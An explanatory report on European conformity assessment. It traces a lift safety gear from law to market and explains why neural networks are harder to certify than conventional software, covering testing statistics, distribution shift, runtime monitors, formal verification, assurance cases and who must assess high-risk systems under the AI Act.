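# Conformity assessment of AI systems and the future of explainability requirements

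## What is conformity assessment, and who takes part in it?

Conformity assessment means showing whether something meets requirements set in advance. Examples include car crash tests, boiler inspections, audits of hospital procedures and the certification of heart valves. Testing laboratories, inspectors and certifiers carry out the assessments, and public bodies supervise them. Most of their methods were developed for manufactured goods. The European Union has extended the system to artificial intelligence through its AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) to complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The high-risk class includes uses in areas such as education, employment and critical infrastructure (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment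 procedures under the AI Act*).

The usual vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 17000. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether in a law, a standard or a technical specification. What is assessed can be a product, process, service, person, organisation, set of data or claim. EU law has nearly the same definition but uses "whether" instead of "that", which makes it clearer that an assessment may find the requirements are not fulfilled.

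Nobody can therefore assess conformity until the requirements have been stated, and passing shows only that those requirements were met. A certified lift may still be slow and badly lit if the requirements allow it.

### First, second and third parties

How much a result can be trusted depends a good deal on who produced it. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that makes or supplies the object checks it. The assessment is still first-party if the organisation hires a consultant, because the consultant works under its control. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as an airline that audits its parts supplier. ISO/IEC also place consumer groups and regulators in this category. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the object.

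The name of the statement issued at the end of an assessment depends on who makes it and what it covers. A maker's own statement is a declaration. A third party's statement is a certification if it covers a product, process or person, and an accreditation if it covers the competence of an organisation that does assessments.

EU product law uses both first-party and third-party assessment. Legislators choose from a set of procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from CEN-CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, describes them all. Under module A, known as internal control, the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself. Under the stricter modules, an outside body examines the design, the products, the manufacturer's quality management system (its documented procedures for designing, checking and correcting what it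 makes) or some combination of these. European law allows internal control for many high-risk AI systems but never for lifts, so a lift component is a good example of the whole procedure.

### One lift component, from law to market

A passenger lift has a safety gear, a set of jaws on the car that clamps onto the guide rails if the car falls or runs too fast. An annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014), the Lifts Directive, requires this device. It must be independent of the ropes or other means of suspension. It must be able to stop the car at its rated load and at the highest speed the installer anticipates, without harming the people inside, however the car is loaded. The directive does not specify a grade of steel, a shape for the jaws or the deceleration that counts as harmful.

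Engineers get those figures from standards, which the European Commission asks a standards organisation to write. For example, a decision by the European Commission (2025) records a request for rules on evacuating people with disabilities by lift. For lifts, the organisation is CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, whose technical committee on lifts drafts the text. CEN's *Safety rules for the construction and installation of lifts* (2020), usually cited as EN 81-50, contains separate examination procedures for safety gears, door locks, buffers and the governors that detect overspeed.

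The manufacturer then applies to a notified body, an assessment organisation that an EU member state has designated for this work. The manufacturer chooses the body, but must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. It sends drawings, calculations, a risk analysis, test reports and a specimen of the safety gear. The notified body checks that the documented design is adequate and that the specimen matches it, then tests the specimen or has a laboratory do so. The 2014 edition of the standard, which SIST's *Safety rules for the construction and installation of lifts* (2014) reproduces for Slovenia, requires the measuring instruments to be accurate to within 1 per cent for forces, distances and speeds and 2 per cent for decelerations, so two laboratories that test the same safety gear should get nearly the same result.

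If the specimen passes, the notified body issues an EU-type examination certificate, which covers the design. If it fails, the body must refuse the certificate, give detailed reasons, and inform the other notified bodies, so the manufacturer cannot hide the refusal by applying to another one. If the manufacturer later changes the design in a way that may affect conformity, the body reviews the change and decides whether the certificate still holds or further tests are needed.

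Certifying a design does not guarantee that every unit produced will match it, so the manufacturer must also accept either random checks of finished components or audits of its system for final inspection and testing. (It can instead avoid type examination by having a notified body approve a quality system that covers both design and production.) The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the component. The signature makes the manufacturer, not the notified body, legally responsible for compliance. According to a type-examination report by Liftinstituut (2022), a Dutch notified body, each declaration must carry Liftinstituut's name and identification number and the certificate number, so that anyone holding the component can trace who examined the design.

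Once the component is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the technical documentation, which the manufacturer must keep for ten years. A manufacturer that has reason to think its product does not meet the requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must alert the authorities immediately if it is dangerous.

It is hard to tell how much conformity assessment improves lift safety. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Lifts Directive 2014/33/EU* (2026) found no official statistics on lift accidents, because no law requires anyone to report them. It relied instead on figures from the European Lifts Association, which represents manufacturers. Those figures show a marked fall in deaths and severe accidents, but they do not separate old lifts from new ones or distinguish causes, and they include only what the companies chose to share. So even for a mature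 product like lifts, the case for certification depends more on the soundness of the procedure than on measured results.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

EN 81-50 is a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Following such a standard is voluntary. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Fourteen standards for lifts currently provide it.

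The presumption changes what the notified body has to do. When a manufacturer has followed the standard, the body checks that it applied the standard correctly. When a manufacturer has not followed the standard, which the European Commission's *Lifts* page confirms is allowed, the body has to decide whether an unfamiliar design satisfies the directive itself, which does not define "harmful" deceleration. That is slower and leaves more to judgement. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the presumption's effect as a shift in the burden of evidence, because the company can point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail. The company still has to comply with the law, and the presumption can turn out to be wrong.

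The Commission cites a standard separately from its publication, sometimes much later. The successor to EN 81-50 was published in 2026. *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2026), the catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists it as valid from 1 July but shows no associated directive. Until the Commission cites the new standard, a manufacturer who follows it in full gains no presumption of conformity.

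Before a harmonised standard is cited, independent consultants appointed by the Commission check that it covers the law. They examine the annex in each standard that maps its clauses to legal provisions. Bisconti and Galisai argue that if the mapping is vague, the presumption of conformity is weak and companies face more litigation. The arrangement therefore depends on somebody being able to turn a requirement such as "must not harm the occupants" into a number and a test.

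### Who checks the checkers

A buyer of lifts cannot judge whether a laboratory in another country is competent, so conformity assessment relies on a chain in which each organisation vouches for the next. The standards body supplies the requirements and test methods. The conformity assessment body (a laboratory, an inspection firm or a certifier) applies them to the product. A national accreditation body examines the conformity assessment body and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent. Each EU country has a single accreditation body. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German one, describe it as a sovereign, non-profit public authority, whereas the assessment bodies beneath it are mostly private.

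Even an accredited certifier becomes a notified body only after a public authority in the member state notifies the Commission and the other member states, who can object. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate. Without one, they have two months and the authority must itself supply evidence of the certifier's competence, so accreditation is optional but makes notification easier. The authority must also restrict, suspend or withdraw the notification if the body stops meeting its obligations. Accreditation bodies must themselves meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and mutual agreements among them let a certificate from one country count in another.

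The system's obvious weak point is that the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this contractual tie in the case of AI. The Lifts Directive tries to limit the problem by barring notified bodies from consultancy work that could compromise their independence, and from any part in designing or selling the lifts they assess. It also forbids tying assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments. These rules do more to address the individual assessor's incentives than the firm's interest in keeping its clients. For the latter, the system relies on the accreditor and the notifying authority being willing to act.

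### Four kinds of assessment

"Certified" can describe different kinds of work, each requiring a different skill from the assessor. CEN-CENELEC match the main kinds to the international standards that an assessment body must meet to be accredited. The third column gives the nearest counterpart in the lift example.

| Kind of assessment | What the assessor does | In the lift example | Competence standard |
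|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measures a characteristic by a set procedure | A laboratory measures how the safety gear stops a loaded car | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | Examines an item and judges it against requirements | An inspector checks the finished lift in its building | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Management-system certification | Audits an organisation's procedures | An auditor visits the factory and reads its quality records | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
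| Product certification | Reviews the evidence and attests that a product meets requirements | A certifier issues the certificate for the design | ISO/IEC 17065 |

Testing yields a measurement, which someone else may interpret. Inspection leaves more room for professional judgement, particularly where the requirement is general. In practice the two are combined. The final inspection of a lift, for instance, includes running it empty and at maximum load, cutting its power, and loading it to 1.25 times its rated load to see whether anything bends. Product certification uses both testing and inspection. Liftinstituut, for example, certifies products under ISO/IEC 17065, according to its *Regulation Product Certification*.

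Management-system certification is the kind of conformity assessment that people most often misunderstand. It attests that an organisation follows suitable procedures, but a certified factory can still make a poor brake. Sometimes, though, procedures are the best evidence available. CEN-CENELEC report that under the EU's former medical device directives, notified bodies insisted on a full quality assurance system for devices containing software, because nobody can test software exhaustively. The current rules dropped this obligation, but CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has chosen to do without such a system. Assessors had therefore begun to give more weight to how a product was developed, and less to the finished product, well before they had to assess neural networks.

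### Written rules and learned weights

A bank could use a rule-based system to decide on loans. This is software that follows explicit rules which people wrote and can read. One rule might refuse applicants whose monthly debt repayments exceed 40 per cent of their income. The program would then refuse someone who earns 3,000 euros a month and repays 1,350, which is 45 per cent. An assessor can read the rule that caused the refusal, ask whether it is lawful, and check that the program passes an applicant with the same income who repays 1,200 euros and refuses one who repays 1,201.

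The other option is a neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. The bank gives a training program its records of past loans, and the program adjusts thousands of weights until the network's predictions fit what those borrowers did. For a new applicant, the network multiplies income, debts and the other inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this over several layers. The result is a number, such as a 31 per cent chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 25 per cent. An assessor can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but none of the weights is a debt limit. The amount of debt that leads to a refusal may be 1,200 euros for one applicant and 1,700 for the next, depending on the rest of the file, so checking the threshold for one applicant reveals little about the threshold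 for others.

The network here lacks explainability, which is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in terms that a particular audience can use. For example, the applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, while the assessor wants to know whether the system treats thousands of applicants lawfully. A printout of the weights helps neither of them. Using written rules does not guarantee explainability either, since a program with ten thousand interacting rules can also be too complex for people to understand.

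An engineer can explain why the safety gear's jaws hold, and a laboratory can confirm it to within 1 per cent. Bisconti and Galisai argue that for many AI systems nobody can yet give a mechanistic explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety, so the evidence has to come from tests, statistics and structured argument. If they are right, can a chain of standards writers, assessors and accreditors that developed around products like the safety gear certify behaviour that a system has learned from data? And what explanation of that behaviour should the law, and the people who apply it, require?

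## Why is a neural network harder to certify than ordinary software?

Nobody can test ordinary software completely either. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years. Certifiers accept such programs because they also have evidence from how the software was written. Its developers stated in advance what it must do, linked each requirement to the code that implements it, measured how much of the code the tests exercised, and had a colleague read the code. All of this evidence is weaker for a neural network, so certifiers have to rely more on testing. Testing can support a modest claim about how often a system fails, but not the extremely low failure rates that aircraft makers, for example, have to demonstrate.

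### Requirements, traceability, coverage and review

An assessor can measure whether a car's brake controller meets a requirement such as delivering full pressure to the wheels within 150 milliseconds of the driver pressing the pedal. The natural requirement for a camera system that looks for people is to detect every pedestrian on the road, which is harder to assess because somebody must first define a pedestrian. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged adoption of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the difficult example of a person in a wheelchair. People pushing bicycles or half hidden behind vans are no easier to classify.

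Developers train a network for this job because nobody has managed to write a full description of it. They collect labelled images and choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The images and the formula serve in place of a written specification. If the images leave something out, an assessor has no written requirement that would reveal the gap.

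Engineers can solve part of this problem. Some existing standards for safety sensors define the detection of a person in measurable terms, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a set tolerance. That definition applies whatever technology processes the image. Engineers can also write requirements for the data. In one driving example in TR 5469, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, pixel by pixel, and a third person repeats the work on a random 10 per cent of the images. An assessor can check all of this, but even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that the trained network behaves as intended.

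Traceability is also weaker in a neural network. In conventional software, an assessor can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and can trace each line of code back to the requirement that justifies it, which exposes code that nobody asked for. A network has no line of code like the one that sets the loan program's 40 per cent debt limit. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that people cannot interpret the weights, which limits any direct link between a requirement and its implementation.

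Safety measures in a neural network are also not separable. In ordinary software, engineers normally design each safeguard so that it does not interfere with the others, then test it individually. If a team adds a thousand images of wheelchair users to a neural network's training set to improve their detection, retraining adjusts the same weights that the network uses to detect cyclists at dusk, and it may then detect cyclists less well. The team has to retest everything, and nobody can identify which weights contain the fix.

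Structural coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised the code. The most demanding version in common use, which aviation authorities expect for the most critical software, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule that refuses a loan when the debt ratio exceeds 40 per cent and the applicant has no guarantor, three test applicants are enough: one with high debt and no guarantor, one with low debt and no guarantor, and one with high debt and a guarantor. If a branch has not run after the engineers have tested every requirement, either they forgot a test or the program contains something that no requirement calls for. Structural coverage works because the branches in the code correspond, at least roughly, to the cases in the problem.

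A neural network performs the same multiplications for every applicant, so it has no branches that a test could leave unexecuted. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. The network could pass that test and still be wrong about every other applicant.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed measuring how thoroughly a network has been tested by its neuron coverage, the share of its units that at least one test has activated strongly. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that generating tests to raise this score exposed fewer defects and produced less natural inputs. Counting combinations of units would be closer to coverage in ordinary code, but it is infeasible. In a common design, each unit either passes its signal on or blocks it, and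 each pattern of passing and blocking resembles one path through a program. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Reviewers can read ordinary code and catch mistakes that tests miss, such as a limit of 0.04 where the policy has 0.4. With a neural network, they can read only the surrounding software, which loads the weights and multiplies the matrices. TR 5469 treats those libraries as ordinary software, subject to coding rules, static analysis and coverage targets. These checks are worth doing because a bug in the library can corrupt every output, but they do not detect faults in the weights. Methods for explaining a network's outputs only partly make up for this.

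### What the safety standards allow

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. For random hardware faults, each level corresponds to a range of permitted failure rates. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are design faults, and for these the standard has tables of techniques that developers should use at each level. In effect, the tables list the kinds of evidence that are hard to produce for a neural network.

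The 2010 edition deals with AI in one row of one table, headed "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". At SIL 1, the technique is neither recommended nor advised against (*AI at work*, 2021). Above SIL 1, it is "not recommended", according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices. The row covers only software that corrects faults, and "not recommended" is not a ban. But *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024), which has a co-author at the German certifier TÜV Nord, reports that people interpret the standard as advising against AI even for diagnostics. Developers worked around this by pairing the AI component with a conventional monitor and assigning the safety requirements to the monitor.

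TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into three classes. A technology is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it entirely under existing safety standards. In Class II, existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. In Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. TR 5469 also classifies how a system uses the AI, from level A1, where the AI can make automated decisions within a safety-related system, to level D, where barriers stop it from affecting the safety function. The AI may continue to learn in operation only at level D.

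Under this scheme, a neural network may perform a safety function itself. In one of the report's examples, a warehouse robot's network turns camera images into a map of distances so that the robot stops when something comes too close. The report puts this network at level A1 and in Class II because methods exist for each property it needs, such as robustness to changed lighting. This test is rather permissive, since a method can exist before anyone has shown that it achieves the failure rate a given SIL requires.

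Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, stresses that the report is purely informative, so nobody can claim to conform to it, although courts may still treat it as describing good practice. He also argues that it describes AI too narrowly, as a store of knowledge that an ordinary algorithm consults to make a prediction. NASA's experiments with a modified F-15 fighter do not fit that description. The neural network's output fed into the commands to the actuators, helping the pilot keep control after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces.

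Binding text is being prepared in the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1. As listed by BSI, the British standards body, the draft covers Class I software directly, but Class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The final vote on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to a catalogue entry for IEC (2026). The new specification is behind, with a committee draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, still open for comment until April 2026. The main standard could therefore allow a manufacturer's network before the extra requirements are final.

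Industries are moving at different speeds. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how ISO/PAS 8800, which covers road vehicles, adapts the usual development cycle by assigning specific safety requirements to the AI system. The railway committee is more cautious. *Railway Applications* sets out its planned amendment to the rail software standard, which would explicitly acknowledge the potential of machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical. In aviation, the European regulator will initially accept no learned components at the two highest assurance levels.

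Most of the new documents replace the lost evidence with evidence about how developers built the network. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes one such process, which the European aviation regulator developed with the company Daedalean. Developers derive data sets from the requirements, train the network, evaluate it on data kept out of training, transfer it to the aircraft's hardware, and check that it still performs as well. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the American regulator worries about this emphasis on process and wants more evaluation of the finished network. That evaluation mostly means testing, and simple arithmetic gives the amount required.

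### How much can testing prove?

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of its inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

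To show that a network fails on no more than 1 input in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, which many developers can manage. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs roughly 47,000 tests. The developer might prefer to correct the fault by retraining, but that produces a different network, so strictly speaking testing has to start again.

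The same formula works for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of tests. The table shows the results for the upper limits that IEC 61508 sets for dangerous failures in continuous use, and for one failure per billion hours, the rate that aviation authorities associate with catastrophic failures of an aircraft system.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running nonstop | 1,000 units |
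|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 failure in 100,000 hours (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Under 1 in 10 million hours (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Under 1 in 100 million hours (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| Under 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

All of this also applies to conventional programs, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli, who worked at NASA, made the argument about them in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined a possible solution, having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and did so independently, they would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But independence needs evidence. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had run 27 separately written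 versions of one program on a million test cases and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argued that measuring how often two versions fail together requires testing the pair for as long as one would have tested a single program.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An observer who starts with no particular opinion about a system's failure rate, and then watches it run for t hours without failure, should put the chance that it runs for another s hours without failure at t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. An observer could be more confident only by having good reasons for confidence before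 the test began.

The reasons for confidence in ordinary software come from its requirements, traceability, coverage and review. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that even these could justify a figure like one failure in a billion hours. Certifiers of aircraft software judge whether the developers worked with enough rigour, and do not calculate such a figure. Ordinary software's advantage over neural networks is therefore smaller than it first looks, because nobody has measured its reliability at these levels either. But it has a long record in service and a form of evidence that experienced people know how to judge, and a neural network has much less of both. Ladkin adds that specialists still disagree about whether statistical evaluation is acceptable for safety-related software at all.

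The best-known calculation for AI concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far they would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing 3 by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet.

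Waymo's driverless taxis have since driven many more miles, passing 100 million in 2025, so 275 million no longer seems unrealistic. But those miles span many versions of the software, while the formula assumes one system that never changes. A certifier also has to decide before deployment, when these miles have not yet been driven.

### When the tests do not match the use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of situations that the system will meet in use. Both assumptions are easy to violate.

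Test cases are often too similar to be independent. At 30 frames a second, 30,000 video frames cover less than 17 minutes of driving, possibly all on one street in the same weather. A developer who counts each frame as a separate test in the formula will greatly overestimate the evidence.

An unrepresentative mix of tests can have a worse effect. A pedestrian detector might pass 30,000 independent tests, all in daylight. The bound of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate would then apply only to daylight. If a tenth of its use is at night, when it misses 1 person in 100, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times that bound. Including a few night scenes would not help much. If they made up 1 per cent of the tests, there would be 300 of them, and passing them all would show only that the failure rate at night is below 1 per cent.

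Engineers call such a difference between test and use a distribution shift, and it can be hard to see. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, the network ranked them correctly 93 per cent of the time on new images from the same hospitals, but only 82 per cent of the time on images from a third. A developer who tested only at the original hospitals would have missed this drop. The network had also learned to recognise almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. That was a useful clue during training, because pneumonia was much more common at one of the two, but it was no help elsewhere.

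Shifts in the data can reduce a neural network's accuracy even when nobody can see them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a famous collection of photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original.

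Conventional software also receives inputs that its testers did not foresee, but a reader can often work out from the code how it will handle them. For example, a rule that refuses every applicant above 40 per cent will do so even if the applicant comes from a town that was not in the test data. With a neural network, confidence about untested inputs depends mainly on how closely they resemble tested ones. Cima and colleagues therefore treat a match between operating inputs and development data as a prerequisite for any performance guarantee.

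Simulation can produce millions of rare scenes at low cost, including ones too dangerous to stage. But the bound then describes failures in the simulator, so the developer still has to show that simulated fog, for instance, affects the network as real fog does. Under TR 5469, developers should therefore validate the simulator against physical tests before relying on it.

### Narrower conditions, monitors and backups

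One practical response is to limit the claim to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may run, such as a particular warehouse with level floors and constant lighting. Demonstrating a given failure rate still takes the same number of tests, but it is far easier to collect tests that resemble actual use, because the warehouse owner can exclude conditions that a city cannot, such as fog.

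Restricting a system to a defined domain only helps if a person or a device detects when the system leaves it. A light sensor can easily enforce a ban on driving in the dark. A rule excluding objects unlike those in the training images describes the real danger better, but no simple sensor can enforce it.

Developers therefore add runtime monitors, which check the network while it operates. An input monitor checks whether incoming data resemble the training data, and an output monitor checks whether the network's commands stay within safe limits. When either detects a problem, control passes to a conventional backup, which may only cut the power. According to TR 5469, a robust arrangement of this kind is preferable to improving the network alone.

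Each type of monitor has its limits. Range checks on the millions of values in an image rarely reveal a gap in the training data, because each value can be within range on its own. The network's reported confidence is also unreliable, since networks can be wrong with high confidence. Limits on the output are more dependable, but if they are too tight, the network only reproduces what the limiter would do and adds nothing. The system also needs a safe state to fall back on. Klüver and colleagues observe that stopping everything usually makes a factory machine safe, but that the same cannot be assumed of an aircraft in flight or a pacemaker.

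Monitors also face a statistical limit, which follows from the rule of three. Suppose the network fails on 1 input in 10,000 and the monitor catches 999 of every 1,000 failures. Then only 1 input in 10 million leads to harm. But to show that the monitor is that good, the developer needs to see it catch about 3,000 network failures without missing any. Producing that many failures would take around 30 million inputs, the same number needed to test the combined system directly. Developers can provoke failures to save time, but those may differ from the failures that occur naturally. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies here too.

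A simple monitor avoids this problem. If it is an ordinary program of a few hundred lines, engineers can write and trace its requirements, measure coverage and read the code, which restores most of the conventional evidence. This is the strongest case for a conventional backup over a second neural network. But such a backup works only where a short rule can detect danger, such as an object within two metres of a moving robot, and not where recognising the danger is the task that needed a network.

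A backup also has to be switched on. In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Ladkin recounts that the sensors had detected her, but the system kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. Volvo had built the car with automatic braking, but Uber had disabled it in favour of its own system, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

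### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no input within a stated region can produce a forbidden output. Such a proof would remove the need to estimate from samples how often those inputs produce one.

Many neural networks are built from units that either pass a signal on or block it, and the usual verification methods rely on this. Once a tool has fixed which units pass and which block, the whole network reduces to a linear formula that an ordinary solver can check. But there can be a huge number of pass-or-block patterns, so tools rule some out by calculating the range of values that can reach each unit. For example, if a unit's signal lies between 0.2 and 3 for every input in the region being checked, the unit always passes it on, and the tool can ignore the other possibility. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number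 of units.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, made up of 45 networks, each with 5 inputs, 300 units and about 13,000 weights. One of the properties checked was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set bound when another aircraft is far away and much slower. The tool proved some of the properties, found counterexamples to others, and ran out of time on a few.

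The size limit has since risen a great deal, and by 2025 the leading tools could handle some image networks with millions of weights. Those networks are still tiny compared with a large language model. TR 5469 describes proof as feasible for parts of an AI application but hardly for the whole.

The larger proofs also establish much narrower results. Typically they show that, for one particular photograph, changing the brightness of every pixel by a very small amount cannot change the label. This is useful because tiny changes can fool networks badly, but it gives no assurance about the next photograph or about whether the original label was right. The drone networks were also easier to verify because engineers had trained them to compress an existing table of recommended manoeuvres, which provided a specification, and because their inputs were quantities such as distance and speed. Nobody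 can write "contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. Faster provers would make it possible to verify larger networks, but they would not supply that missing requirement.

### Assurance cases

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, many safety engineers want the developer to write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a robot will not strike a person in a particular warehouse. Narrower claims would together justify it, for instance that the network detects people at the required rate, that the test scenes match the warehouse, and that the backup stops the robot in time. The developer supports each of these with test results, proofs, audits or further argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the University of York,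 gives a pattern for such arguments in six stages, from setting the scope to deployment.

An assurance case suits neural networks because it can include unfamiliar kinds of evidence and forces the developer to state assumptions. For example, a bare test report can leave out the assumption that the test data match the conditions of use, but an assurance case should state it as a claim and support it, so that an assessor can challenge it.

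But a safety case is only as good as the judgement of the people who write and review it. Unlike two laboratories measuring the same lift brake, two assessors who read the same argument may honestly disagree about whether 300 foggy scenes are enough. Developers also start from the conclusion they want. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft with a completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe, and had treated the work as paperwork.

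Some engineers try to counter this bias by having the developer list the reasons each claim might be false and then provide evidence against each one. To claim that the detector works in the warehouse, for example, the developer would have to address the objections that workers may wear reflective clothing, crouch behind pallets or carry large boxes. This makes a carelessly prepared case easier to spot, but it doesn't address objections that neither the developer nor the assessor has thought of, and there may be many of those for a system without a complete specification.

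## How does European law decide who must assess a high-risk AI system?

Assessing a neural network takes judgement as well as measurement, so it matters who does it. Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, the choice of assessor depends less on the technology than on what the system is for and which other laws cover it. A company selling software that ranks job applicants assesses the software itself, while one selling an insulin pump controlled by a neural network needs an outside assessor. A company selling face recognition also needs an outside assessor, unless it has followed a full set of approved standards. The European Parliament and Council changed these rules in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, before the requirements for high-risk systems had begun to apply.

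### What makes a system high-risk

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product that contains it.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that scores the applicants would not, because the Act allows no exemption for systems that profile people.

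For products, Annex I lists the relevant EU safety laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. AI in these areas is high-risk if it is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires a third party to assess the product.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the term "safety component" with household gas appliances. An AI system that makes combustion more efficient is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save energy. A system that only learns when the household wants heating is not a safety component, because the worst its failure could cause is a cold house or a higher bill. The 2026 amendment added a similar distinction to the Act, under which AI used solely for purposes such as convenience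 or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Under the condition about third-party assessment, AI inside a product is not high-risk if the product law lets manufacturers assess the product themselves. Those manufacturers avoid the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as well as the outside review.

Article 43 determines only who checks a high-risk system against those requirements, and how. The requirements are the same for every high-risk system the article covers, and they concern risk management, training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

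### Ranking job applicants

A tool that ranks CVs falls under employment, so its provider must use internal control, which Annex VI of the Act describes in three steps. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules on matters such as data handling, testing and incident reporting. Next, it examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements. It might check whether the training data resemble the people who will apply, whether the tool marks down women or older applicants, and whether a recruiter can overrule it. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

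AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, advises providers to test the system as well as read the documents, and to record how they checked each requirement. Annex VI does not specify which tests to run or how much testing is enough. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds a digital CE marking. Nobody outside the company needs to review the evidence unless a market surveillance authority asks for it.

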